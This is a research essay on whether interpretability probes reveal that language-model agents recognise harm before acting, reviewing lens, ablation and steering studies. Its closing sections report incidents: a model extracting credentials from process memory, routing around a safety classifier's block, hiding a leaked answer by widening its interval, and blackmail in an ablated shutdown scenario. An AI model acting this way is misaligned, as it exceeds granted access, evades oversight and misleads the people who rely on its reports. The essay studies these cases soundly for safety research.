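In the experiment most relevant to harm probes, researchers took ordinary contrast vectors for unspoken concepts of this kind and split each into its J-space component, which held 10% to 15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping only the J-space components changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping only the remainders did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space. So most of what a probe can decode about a concept may have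 little direct influence on the model's reasoning. A harm probe could likewise be accurate even if the harm isn't available to the computation that selects the command.

However, a model may not use a representation that is in its J-space. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when asked to name the language, and changed its choice of a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the model only had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, so it wasn't using that representation for this task.

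Information can also affect the output without entering the J-space. When a model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no character count appeared in the lens. When asked for the count, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at many positions. A question can therefore bring something into the J-space that was not there before, which is another reason to distrust answers an agent gives after the damage. An agent could also respond to a folder's ownership through a well-practised routine while the lens shows nothing about owners. Gurnee and colleagues accept that practised misbehaviour might escape the lens in the same way.

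The lens also lists words without showing how they relate. If "colleagues", "files" and "delete" all appear at the decision position, the agent may have inferred that its command will destroy the colleagues' files, or it may be representing three separate facts about its surroundings. Moving the six owners from the target folder to a neighbouring one, as in the paired test suggested earlier, would help tell these cases apart. If words such as "loss" or "damage" concerned this deletion, they should then disappear from the lens's output.

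Anthropic invited outside responses to the work, which appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. There, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports replicating the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He is persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate steps, but calls the lens an approximation that will miss some concepts and produce false positives. On some of his Qwen prompts, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, which weakens the case that the model took two steps on those prompts. He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

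Other contributors question the comparison with the human mind. In global workspace theories, information becomes conscious by entering a shared space that many processes can read. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed one such theory, wrote that the paper had not fully demonstrated the sudden, all-or-nothing entry they expect, though analyses added later partly addressed this. Patrick Butlin and colleagues find the case for a workspace inconclusive. These doubts matter less for harm probes, which depend only on the narrower claim that some information is available for flexible use and some isn't.

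Nanda's objection to one experiment matters more. In a test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threatening", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers ablated about 28 directions for words like "fake" and "scenario", it did so in 13. The model may have held back at first because it recognised the scenario as unreal. But the ablation also makes the model less likely to write such words in its reasoning, and Nanda points out that their absence could itself have changed what the model did next. The scenario also shows that words for coercion can be active before the model chooses not to coerce, as it did in every run without the ablation.

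### The reminder test

Researchers can also test for retrieval without examining the model's internal states. They mention the relevant fact just before the action and see whether the agent acts differently. In the disk case, they might insert "Six colleagues have files in /data/shared" before the deletion command, repeating a fact already in the listing. The reminder should stop an agent that had overlooked the harm, but change little if the agent had already taken the harm fully into account.

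In the toy model, this reasoning holds if a reminder restores the harm representation to its normal strength, h = 1. The unretrieved agent's m then falls from 1 to −1 and it stops, while the outweighed and disconnected agents already have h = 1 and carry on. But if the reminder adds 1 to the current value of h, the outweighed agent stops too, and a change in behaviour would not distinguish it from the unretrieved agent.

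A reminder also works as an instruction. People rarely mention a folder's owners just before an agent deletes it unless they want the agent to take care, and a model trained on human conversation may infer this. The reminder could then make the agent give more weight to a harm it had already represented, or treat freeing disk space as less urgent. In the toy model, all three agents stop if the pull of the task weakens enough.

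Even neutral wording may not avoid this. Gurnee and colleagues told models to copy an unrelated sentence while thinking about a concept. Mentioning the concept could activate it in the lens almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model to ignore the concept activated it less, but still more than not mentioning it. These were copying tasks rather than agent runs, but they suggest that researchers can't mention a harm without partly directing the model's attention to it. The next section covers the effect of an explicit BLOCK cue, which is much closer to an order.

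Control reminders help to separate these effects. Here is a hypothetical set of results, with 100 runs for each version.

| Sentence inserted before the command | What it tests | Deletions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary behaviour | 80 |
| "/data/shared was created in March." | An interruption about the folder | 78 |
| "Six colleagues have files in /data/archive." | The mention of colleagues | 70 |
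| "Please be careful." | A request for caution | 55 |
| "Six colleagues have files in /data/shared." | The relevant fact | 30 |

All the facts should already be in the agent's input, so that none of the sentences gives it new information. The comparison between the two folders is the most informative, because the sentences differ only in whether the colleagues' files are in the target folder. Here that difference accounts for 40 of the 50 deletions that the reminder prevents. The plea for caution prevents 25, so an instruction alone could explain much of the reminder's effect. A remark about the target folder also probably implies a stronger request for care than a remark about another folder, so the 40 may overestimate the effect of retrieval.

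A further control uses runs in which the agent has just written in its reasoning that the deletion would destroy the colleagues' files. Because the agent has already retrieved this knowledge, a reminder can do little more to help retrieval. If the reminder still prevents as many deletions as before, it is probably working as an instruction or making the agent give the harm more weight. If it prevents far fewer, retrieval becomes a better explanation of its original effect. The runs aren't fully comparable, since agents that state the harm and carry on may be more likely to delete the files with or without a reminder.

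A training experiment by Gurnee and colleagues approximates a reminder that leaves no text in the input. They interrupted partial agent runs with questions, such as what the most honest next step would be, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer by reflecting on ethical principles. They then tested the model without interruptions by having it write a progress summary in 27 long transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Training lowered the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, and words such as "honestly" and "truth" became more active in the lens before it began to write.

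Ablating the directions for these and similar words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. The toy model predicts this pattern for unretrieved knowledge, where removing the representation changes nothing but supplying it changes the action. On a second test, in which the system prompt told the model to deceive users, the same kind of ablation also made the untrained model worse, raising its score from 0.38 to 0.48. Some of the ethical considerations were apparently already active in the untrained model on that test and restraining it. The training may also have made the model give more weight to honesty. The words name general principles rather than a particular harm, so a version for the disk case would have to train reflections about who owns the files.

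## Whether the harm representation affects the action

A harm representation can be active at the decision position without changing the command. If an agent represents the colleagues' loss and deletes the folder anyway, the representation may have influenced the choice but been outweighed, or it may have had no influence at all. To tell which, researchers have to change the representation and measure the effect on the choice. So far they have done this mostly with answers and scored preferences, and rarely with agents that run commands.

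### Encoded but unused information

Neural networks often encode properties that are useless for their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the training data contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Yet a probe on a network trained on these pairs identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

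Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When the same kind of network started from random vectors, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Ravichander and colleagues also found that networks can encode a property well above chance even when it appears in the training data as random noise.

This incidental encoding is a serious problem for harm probes. A language model learns from billions of sentences in which it matters whether something belongs to other people, so its activations may carry this information in almost any context, even when the information doesn't affect which command the model writes.

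### Removing information and measuring behaviour

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test of whether a model uses the information a probe finds.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the probe's directions from the activations, as in the ablation formula given earlier.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its directions too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
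4. Let the model continue from the altered activations and measure how well it does its task.

One experiment removed chosen directions from the internal states of BERT, an early language model, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. BERT's accuracy before the removal was 94%. A control experiment removed the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
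|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could detect where phrases start, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Removing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's predictions far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT was using it. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy in detecting a property had almost no correlation with how much removing that property hurt BERT's predictions.

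The last row shows why the control is necessary. Removing any 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions ruins its predictions, so most of that drop can't be attributed to the loss of information about grammatical relations. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the removed labels as an extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing the information about grammatical relations had also removed other information.

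Whether a model uses a property can also depend on the task. In the experiment above, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When that word was hidden, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, slightly below the 57.3% measured after random removal. An agent might use information about ownership when it answers questions but not when it writes commands. An amnesic test for the disk case would therefore have to remove the ownership information while the agent is choosing a command.

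Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied a similar test to the components of a single probe. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively and had it label factual statements "True" or "False". A truth probe from earlier research separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

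Ablating the 16 features most aligned with the probe changed 6% of the model's answers. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 12%, and ablating 16 random ones changed less than 1%. But the probe-aligned features had more than three times as much effect on the probe's score as the features from both lists. A researcher who judged an ablation by how much it lowered the probe's score would have chosen the features that had less effect on the model's answers.

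The paper's title somewhat overstates its results. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18% of the answers, so this direction affected behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues also selected 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's score, which depends on how active they are. Ablating these features changed 17.6% of answers. The probe's weights alone were misleading partly because a feature can have a large weight but rarely be active.

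The ablations also did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Intervening on a harm direction could likewise change an agent's commands without making them more careful, so researchers need to record how the commands change as well as how many change.

### Judging an action and choosing it

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether a model's recognition that an action is forbidden affects its choice. Their scenarios give the model a task, some facts and a set of tools in a simulated workspace. The scenarios cover 12 kinds of rule, on matters such as consent, data retention and approval. In those used for the main experiments, one tool call would complete the task but break a rule.

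Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2 24B each received every scenario as two prompts. In the judgment prompt, the model had to ALLOW or BLOCK the call, and in the action prompt it had to choose the next call. Across 60 scenarios with held-out kinds of rule, Qwen judged the call forbidden but still preferred it in 16, Mistral in 35, and Gemma in all 60.

To measure preference, they calculated a margin for the forbidden call:

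m_A(x) = ℓ(a_t | x) − log Σ exp ℓ(a | x), summed over the alternatives a

Here x is the prompt, a_t is the forbidden call, and ℓ is the average log probability per token that the model assigns to a call. Suppose ℓ is −0.4 for the forbidden call and −1.2 and −1.6 for two alternatives. The exponentials of the alternatives' values add up to 0.50, and the logarithm of that is −0.69, so the margin is −0.4 − (−0.69) = 0.29. Lowering the margin weakens the preference for the forbidden call. For judgments, the margin is log p(ALLOW) − log p(BLOCK).

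The researchers then checked whether information about the rule was still present when the model chose an action. They trained probes on activations from the judgment prompts to separate permitted calls from forbidden ones, then applied the same probes to the action prompts. The labels came from the rules, not the model's answers. The prompts left out telltale words such as "ALLOW" and "BLOCK", and the test scenarios involved kinds of rule absent from training. The highest AUROCs across 41 to 65 layers were between 0.756 and 0.875. Choosing the best layer makes these results look somewhat better than they are, but the information was clearly still present.

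To test whether the harm representation affects the action, *Did the Agent Know?* uses gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to an activation changes a margin fastest. Averaging the gradients of the judgment margin and the action margin separately over training scenarios gives a judgment direction and an action direction. The paper scales both directions to the same length, adds each at the decision position, and measures how far the margins move towards safety.

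| Model | Probe AUROC on action prompts | Judgment direction: effect on judgment | Judgment direction: effect on action | Action direction: effect on action | Ratio of action effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.875 | 0.88 | 0.0020 | 0.0951 | 2.1% |
| Gemma | 0.840 | 42.66 | −0.0017 | 0.0457 | 3.6% |
| Mistral | 0.756 | 6.52 | 0.0007 | 0.0641 | 1.0% |

The judgment direction strongly changed the judgments but barely changed the action preferences. The ratio ignores signs, and Gemma's 3.6% is a small push towards the forbidden call. At other strengths, including pushes towards ALLOW, the ratio stayed below 11%. The results for ALLOW make it less likely that the direction failed to change the action preferences only because the model's representation of prohibition was already at its maximum.

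Judgment and action came from separate prompts in this experiment, so Chen and colleagues also put them in one sequence. The model's text contained "Safety judgment: BLOCK", followed by a request for the final action. They pushed the activation just before the word BLOCK but kept the word fixed. This moved the judgment margin by 4.2 to 18.7, but its effect on the later action was indistinguishable from that of a random push.

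In another version, they replaced the activation before the judgment instead of adding a direction to it. The replacement came from a matching scenario in which the rule permitted the call. The action preference again barely changed when the written judgment stayed the same. In 10 of Mistral's 120 swaps, however, the judgment changed from ALLOW to BLOCK or the reverse, and the model then received the new word. The action margin moved by 0.135 in those swaps and almost not at all in the others.

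The written judgment seems to affect the action much more than the internal state that produced it. Inserting "Safety judgment: BLOCK" rather than "Safety judgment: ALLOW" into the action prompt changed the action margin by 0.152 for Mistral, 0.132 for Qwen and 0.099 for Gemma. These effects are larger than those of the action direction, although some of the difference may come from ALLOW encouraging the call.

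A single average direction might miss other ways in which judgment influences action. The researchers therefore compared the space spanned by the 16 most important directions for judgment with the corresponding space for action. They measured overlap as the average squared cosine between the two spaces, which is 100% for identical spaces. At the layers they highlight, the overlap was 2.5% for Qwen, 3.3% for Gemma and 0.9% for Mistral, compared with about 0.3% for random spaces. Two estimates of the space for the same task, made from separate halves of the training scenarios, overlapped by 42% to 55%, so noisy estimates can't explain the low overlap between judgment and action.

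The researchers also split the action direction into a part inside the judgment space and a part outside it, and rescaled both to full length. For Mistral, the outside part was as effective as the whole direction (0.0240 against 0.0238). But the inside part had an effect of 0.0113, nearly half as much, so changes within the judgment space can influence Mistral's actions, although the researchers needed the action gradients to find out how.

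### Limits of the judgment–action experiment

The prompt states the rule in these scenarios, so the models only have to apply it and never have to recall from training that something is dangerous. In the disk case, the agent has to infer the harm. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents fail to recall such knowledge, or how much it would influence their actions if they recalled it. A model may also give different weight to breaking a workplace policy than to destroying someone's work.

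The percentages also need careful interpretation because the action direction was built to change the action margin. For small pushes, any other direction's effect is proportional to the cosine of its angle with the steepest direction. Two random directions in Qwen's 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√5120, or 1.4%, so the judgment direction, at 2.1%, did little better than a random one would. This supports the claim that it has no special influence on action. But 2.1% doesn't measure the share of the choice that depends on safety, because the steepest direction combines everything that could change the choice. A harm representation with a real influence might still score only 10% or 20%.

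It is also unclear whether the judgment direction represents prohibition. It comes from the gradient of the log probabilities of two words, so it may mostly control which word the model writes. There is no obvious reason why pushing the model towards writing "BLOCK" would affect its choice between tool calls. The probe uses a separate direction, which is the better candidate for a representation of the rule. Adding and removing that direction while the model chooses an action would be a more informative test.

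Finally, Chen and colleagues scored a fixed list of calls, without any written reasoning, instead of letting the models generate actions freely. They reported changes in the margin, not counts of changed actions. The action direction itself moved the margin by less than 0.1, so the forbidden call would still score higher in our example. An agent that reasons in writing might write its own "BLOCK", and the results with the inserted word suggest that this could change its next action.

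Of the five states described earlier, these results fit the disconnected agent best. In the toy model, adding to the harm representation does not change that agent's action either. But the results show the disconnection only for the internal state that controls the written judgment. The model may have other representations of the rule that do influence its actions.

### Recognising a need and acting on it

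Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, found a similar separation in a decision unrelated to harm. They gave four models 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions. They counted a tool as necessary for a model if the model got the answer wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. They then gave the models a calculator or a search tool. The models' decisions about whether to use it disagreed with this standard on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

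The researchers trained one probe to predict whether a tool was necessary and another to predict whether the model would call it. In the late layers at the last token, just before the model responds, the two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal. In the two models they traced case by case, most mismatches between whether a tool was necessary and whether the model called it occurred when the necessity probe was right but the model did something else. Many of these occurred even when the probe was very confident.

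Orthogonal probe directions do not show that necessity and action are unrelated in the model, though. Suppose every activation has the form (t, t). A necessity probe with weights (1, 0) and an action probe with weights (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but both give each activation the score t. Real activations also have strongly correlated dimensions, so a low cosine is only weak evidence of separation. Chen and colleagues have better evidence because they shifted activations along their directions and measured the effects.

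The case-by-case tracing is also biased towards finding failures of action. The necessity probe was trained on the correct labels, so it is usually right, and the method attributes most remaining mismatches to the step from recognition to action. But a probe that detected only the length of a sum would produce much the same result. Cheng and colleagues note that the difficulty of arithmetic is visible in the expression, and their necessity probes did worse on factual questions, where difficulty is not visible in the question. Some of the mismatches are also not really errors. For Qwen3-8B, 1,526 of the 1,666 mismatches in arithmetic were calculator calls it didn't need.

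When the researchers forced or prevented tool calls according to the necessity probe, Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate on held-out arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. The probe is therefore useful as a controller, but this result doesn't show whether the model itself uses the information, because the probe's output replaced the model's own choice. To test that, researchers would have to shift the model's activations along the necessity direction and see whether its own tool calls change.

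### Comparing a probe with the model's answers

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report a gap of 53 percentage points between what a model knows and what it does. They gave 400 short descriptions of patients to Qwen 2.5 7B and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Physicians had identified hazards in 144 of them. The model flagged 65 of these, a sensitivity of 45.1%, and wrongly flagged 40 of the other 256. A linear probe on its activations had an AUROC of 98.2%, and the reported gap is the difference between this AUROC and the model's sensitivity.

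This subtraction doesn't measure a gap in knowledge, because AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, whereas sensitivity is the share of hazards caught at one cut-off. The toy probe in the first section had an AUROC of 89% and caught two of the three harmful cases (67%) at a cut-off of 0.5. Subtracting these figures gives a gap of 22 points, even though both describe the same probe.

In one test by Chen and colleagues, a probe for Qwen ranked every permitted action correctly relative to every forbidden one, giving an AUROC of 1.000, but its balanced accuracy was 50% because the cut-off from the judgment prompts was in the wrong place. A new cut-off raised the balanced accuracy to 97.2%. A model that recognises hazards well but reports only the most alarming ones would have a similar problem, because its cut-off for reporting would be too high.

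It is fairer to compare the two on accuracy. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly and the model's responses were correct in 70%, a gap of 26 points. Even this gap is probably too large, because Basu and colleagues classified the responses with a keyword list that matched "call your doctor" but missed phrases like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list, the model's sensitivity rose to 72.9%.

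The probe may also have learned to recognize wording rather than danger. A physician wrote half of the descriptions, and the rest were messages from real patient encounters. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were in the physician's half, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A classifier that detected only the source of a description would therefore be 80% accurate. The probe had an AUROC of 96.4% in the first layer, before the model had done much processing, which suggests that wording accounts for much of its success.

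The model's task was to say whether there was a hazard. By this report's definition, a model that misses a hazard when asked about it directly is ignorant of it, even if a probe can recover the hazard from its activations. The missed cases may show that the model encoded information that did not reach its answer, but they don't show a model that would have answered correctly and then acted against that answer.

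The paper's attempts to correct the missed hazards are more relevant to whether the harm representation affects the action. The researchers tried four methods, one of them on Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through a layer of labelled concepts.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting hazard concepts to zero (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
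| Raising 20 hazard features from a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not completed at this strength |

The concept method did no better than a random disturbance. It worked best when it suppressed the hazard concepts, the opposite of what one would expect if those concepts helped the model detect danger. Each correction direction was the average activation for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones. At strength 5, the layer 23 direction produced a net gain of 10 detections, while a random direction produced a net loss of 6. This is some evidence that the direction matters, but at least three quarters of the missed hazards remained missed.

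Basu and colleagues suggest that changing the features had no effect because later layers compensated. That is possible, but their autoencoder may also have been poor. It used an average of 1,455 features per token, which is far from sparse, and its training data came from only these 400 cases. They would need to show that changing some feature at that layer can alter the model's answers before the lack of effect could count as evidence that the model doesn't use the hazard features.

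Llama-3.1-8B shows a similar contrast when it should decline to answer. In an informal experiment, a probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. It also declined 27.4% of the answerable ones, so its own balanced accuracy was about 48.5%, slightly below chance and about 49 points below the probe's. The 73-point gap between 97.4% and 24.4% overstates the difference because those percentages measure different things. The model also tended to answer the questions whose activations lay further on the unanswerable side.

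However, the two kinds of question came from different sources, so the probe may have picked up differences in style. Some of the unanswerable questions were hypothetical or matters of opinion, so a thoughtful answer to them isn't necessarily a mistake. The experiment also didn't include an intervention, so the direction might affect refusals in ways these percentages don't measure.

### Artifacts of intervention

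Interventions can produce misleading results of their own. Four problems are especially relevant to harm representations, and each calls for a different control.

| Problem | Mistaken conclusion | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The altered activation is unlike any that occurs naturally | The effect reflects the model's normal behaviour | Copy whole activations from matched runs |
| The intervention activates a dormant pathway | The model normally uses this direction | Test separately the part that varies naturally and the part that changes the output |
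| The intervention damages the model generally | The harm information mattered to the choice | Make random changes of the same size, and test harmless tasks |
| Some of the information survives | The model did not use the information | Train new probes after the removal, including at later layers and other tokens |

Chen and colleagues' judgment pushes may have created unnatural activations. Each push was as long as a natural difference between prompts, but in the shared sequence it moved Gemma's judgment margin by 18.7. Copying in a natural activation from the matched scenario moved the margin by at most about 0.4 in any of the three models. Because the copied activations are realistic, the weak effect on action is harder to dismiss as an artifact. But copying is also a weaker test, because it changed the judgment so little and the model could still read the rule from earlier tokens.

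A numerical example shows how an intervention can activate a dormant pathway. Suppose an activation is (a, b), where a is 2 if a folder is shared and 0 if it is private. The model's choice depends only on b, which is 0 in every normal run, so whether the folder is shared has no effect on the choice. A researcher tests the direction (1, 1), which separates shared folders from private ones perfectly, and copies the component along it from a shared-folder run (2, 0) into a private-folder run (0, 0). The result is (1, 1), and the agent behaves differently because b is now 1.

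The intervention has switched on a pathway that was never active before, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the agent uses the information about ownership. Copying the whole activation reveals this, because (2, 0) leaves b at 0 and the choice stays the same. The researcher could also change a and b separately, and would find that a carries the information but only b affects the choice.

General damage to a model can look like successful steering. Earlier, we saw that adding a harm direction made one of Hahm and colleagues' agents refuse nearly all harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. Tiwari and colleagues checked that their model still answered "True" or "False" after every ablation, which rules out gibberish but not a general bias towards one answer. A steered agent should still write well-formed commands and delete its own temporary files when asked. It should become more or less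 cautious only when other people's files are at stake. The steering experiments on Claude Mythos Preview, described in the next section, need the same check.

Incomplete removal can make information the model uses look unused. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could recover most of the information, with accuracy only 6 to 13 percentage points below normal. Their method also removes only information that a linear probe can detect. An agent's knowledge of who owns a folder could survive in a nonlinear form, or at the tokens of the listing.

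Removing more is not always the answer, since *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that more powerful interventions may cause more collateral damage. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) treats this as a trade-off between completeness, which measures how fully an intervention changes the intended property, and selectivity, which measures how well it preserves others. It combines the two in a score for reliability:

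R = 2CS / (C + S)

An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64. Doing nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is 0.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same measures and reports a method with perfect completeness in tests on Llama 3 8B and Pythia 70M. But these scores come from separate validation probes, which could miss information that remains. So before concluding that an agent's harm representation is disconnected, researchers should show that several kinds of probe fail to detect the information after its removal. They should also show that the same removal changes the agent's behaviour on a task that requires the information, such as naming the folder's owners.

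## Awareness of wrongdoing in Anthropic's models

The experiments on judgment and action used short scenarios and a fixed list of calls. Anthropic has published evidence about agents doing longer tasks. Its researchers examined the activations of Claude models at moments when the models broke rules or destroyed things. Anthropic writes in its summaries that the models often recognised such acts as transgressive, but the detailed findings are more mixed. Different episodes fit different states from our list of five, and changing the strength of one risk feature had effects that the toy model doesn't predict for any of its three agents.

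### How Anthropic chose the transcripts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview draws on two sets of transcripts. One set came from monitoring the model during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. Researchers picked features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, measured each feature's activity in a sample of transcripts, and flagged any transcript where a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people reviewed the most concerning ones.

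This procedure is good at finding transcripts worth reading. It can't show how often the features accompany wrongdoing, because it only selected transcripts in which a feature was unusually active. Some of the behavior it found was also fairly innocent. In one transcript, the model had to delete files as part of a code change, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered doing this. Anthropic treats the missing tool as an implied restriction, but the model's solution was valid and the files were supposed to be deleted.

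The other set contained destructive or overeager actions from training and from employees' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These transcripts are better evidence about awareness because the researchers searched for a kind of behaviour rather than for an active feature. However, the researchers describe only a few of the transcripts in detail, and all of them come from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic believes that the final version does such things less often and less severely. The features also come from a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, so they could miss a representation of harm in another layer.

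### Three episodes

In the first episode, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the environment lacked the credentials to sign it. When the model reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then looked for credentials in increasingly protected places and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for security risks and data leaks became active at the first intrusive step and grew stronger as the search went on. Another feature, for "unsafe and risky code", peaked when the model proposed the most intrusive step. The activation verbalizer's output described an attempt to extract secrets and included the words "longshot" and "risky".

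Anthropic concludes that the model had some awareness that its actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary, but that neither method gives clear evidence that it knew they were wrong. This distinction is sensible because a model helping an engineer recover their own lost password might use the same techniques and would probably have the same features active. To represent the search as wrong, the model would also have to represent that nobody had authorised it to take these credentials, and it could easily have read the user's reply as encouragement.

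Features related to the task were also active. Some concerned persisting after a failure or trying a fallback method, and a feature associated with discovering a reward grew stronger as the model made progress. Anthropic's researchers "speculate" that the model's desire to achieve the user's goals outweighs its assessment of the risk. They are right to call this speculation, because the same activations would also fit a model whose assessment of the risk is disconnected from its choice of action.

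In the second episode, a safety classifier (a separate system that checks an agent's actions) stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission into a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate. It then left the permission out but arranged the script so the user could add it at launch. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned none of them. From the features alone, one might conclude that the model knew it was doing something wrong.

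According to the verbalizer's descriptions, however, the task legitimately required this arrangement, and leaving the permission to the user was the correct decision. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the circumvention of a check, without showing that the model thought the circumvention was wrong. If so, the agent judged its action acceptable. The equivalent in the disk case would be an agent that represents the colleagues' loss but believes that the user is entitled to clear the folder.

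The evidence for this reading is thin, because the verbalizer may have inferred a justification from the surrounding text. The model's later behaviour fits the reading but doesn't confirm it. When the classifier blocked the workaround too, the model gave up and wrote a clean script. It may have sincerely thought the workaround was allowed and then learned that it wasn't, or it may have expected the classifier to catch a third attempt.

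The third episode began with an accident. The model's instructions forbade it to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked value without disclosing this, and widened its confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. (Anthropic's shorter account of what seems to be the same incident says that the model tried to solve the question independently, so it is unclear how much work of its own it did.)

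No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search. Once the answer appeared, features associated with cheating and with having privileged information became strongly active. The prohibition and the topic of the task had been in the input all along, so they alone can't explain the change. Because these features did activate later in the transcript, their earlier inactivity is more informative.

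The search is therefore a good candidate for unretrieved knowledge. The model had the rule in its input but apparently didn't connect it with the search it was writing. Alternatively, it may have been ignorant, if it couldn't tell that the search would reach the forbidden records. Questioning a copy of the model at that point, with the same input, would distinguish these possibilities.

By the time it submitted the answer, the model clearly knew that it had a problem. The features add limited evidence of this, because the model had already written in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight", and we would expect a feature for avoiding suspicion to be active at those words. More importantly, knowing that using the leak would look bad led the model to change its answer to hide what it had seen instead of disclosing it. If we intervened and measured only whether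 the model submitted the leaked value, we could miss this influence.

### Emotion, rigor and deliberation

To study what leads to destructive actions, Anthropic took real Claude Code transcripts, cut them just before the destructive action, and had the model continue. The original actions included overwriting another developer's work and changing a production database in response to a diagnostic question. Destructive actions were generally less likely when the model deliberated in a thinking block (a stretch of written reasoning), apparently because this made the risks more salient.

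They then steered the model with a large panel of directions. Some were emotion vectors, which they had built by contrasting activations on stories about characters who feel a particular emotion. Others were persona vectors, built by contrasting samples from models prompted to act with different personalities. The researchers added each vector at every token position. Three groups had reliable effects:

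| Direction added | Examples | Deliberation | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | peaceful, relaxed | Less | More |
| Negative emotion | frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Rigor | perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | Fewer |

Anthropic calls the effect of emotion somewhat unexpected. It suggests that positive emotion pushes the model to act now, while negative emotion makes it stop and think, much as bad moods make people ruminate.

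The researchers compared adding each vector with subtracting it, which partly addresses the earlier worry about general damage. If steering only made the model less competent, adding and subtracting the vector would probably have similar effects. But a vector that makes an agent hesitate over everything would also reduce destructive actions. Testing whether the steered model still deletes its own temporary files when asked would help rule this out, but Anthropic's account of the experiment doesn't mention such a test.

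These results make unretrieved knowledge a plausible explanation for many of the destructive acts. Perhaps the model represents the harm only if it stops to think, and the emotion and persona vectors change how often it stops. In the toy model, h would then be 0 in a relaxed agent and 1 in an agent that has deliberated. But thinking might also give more weight to a harm the model had already represented. Researchers could check for this by measuring harm features before and after the thinking block. They could also repeat the steering while preventing the model from writing a thinking block. If the "relaxed" vector still made destructive actions more common, deliberation could not be the whole explanation.

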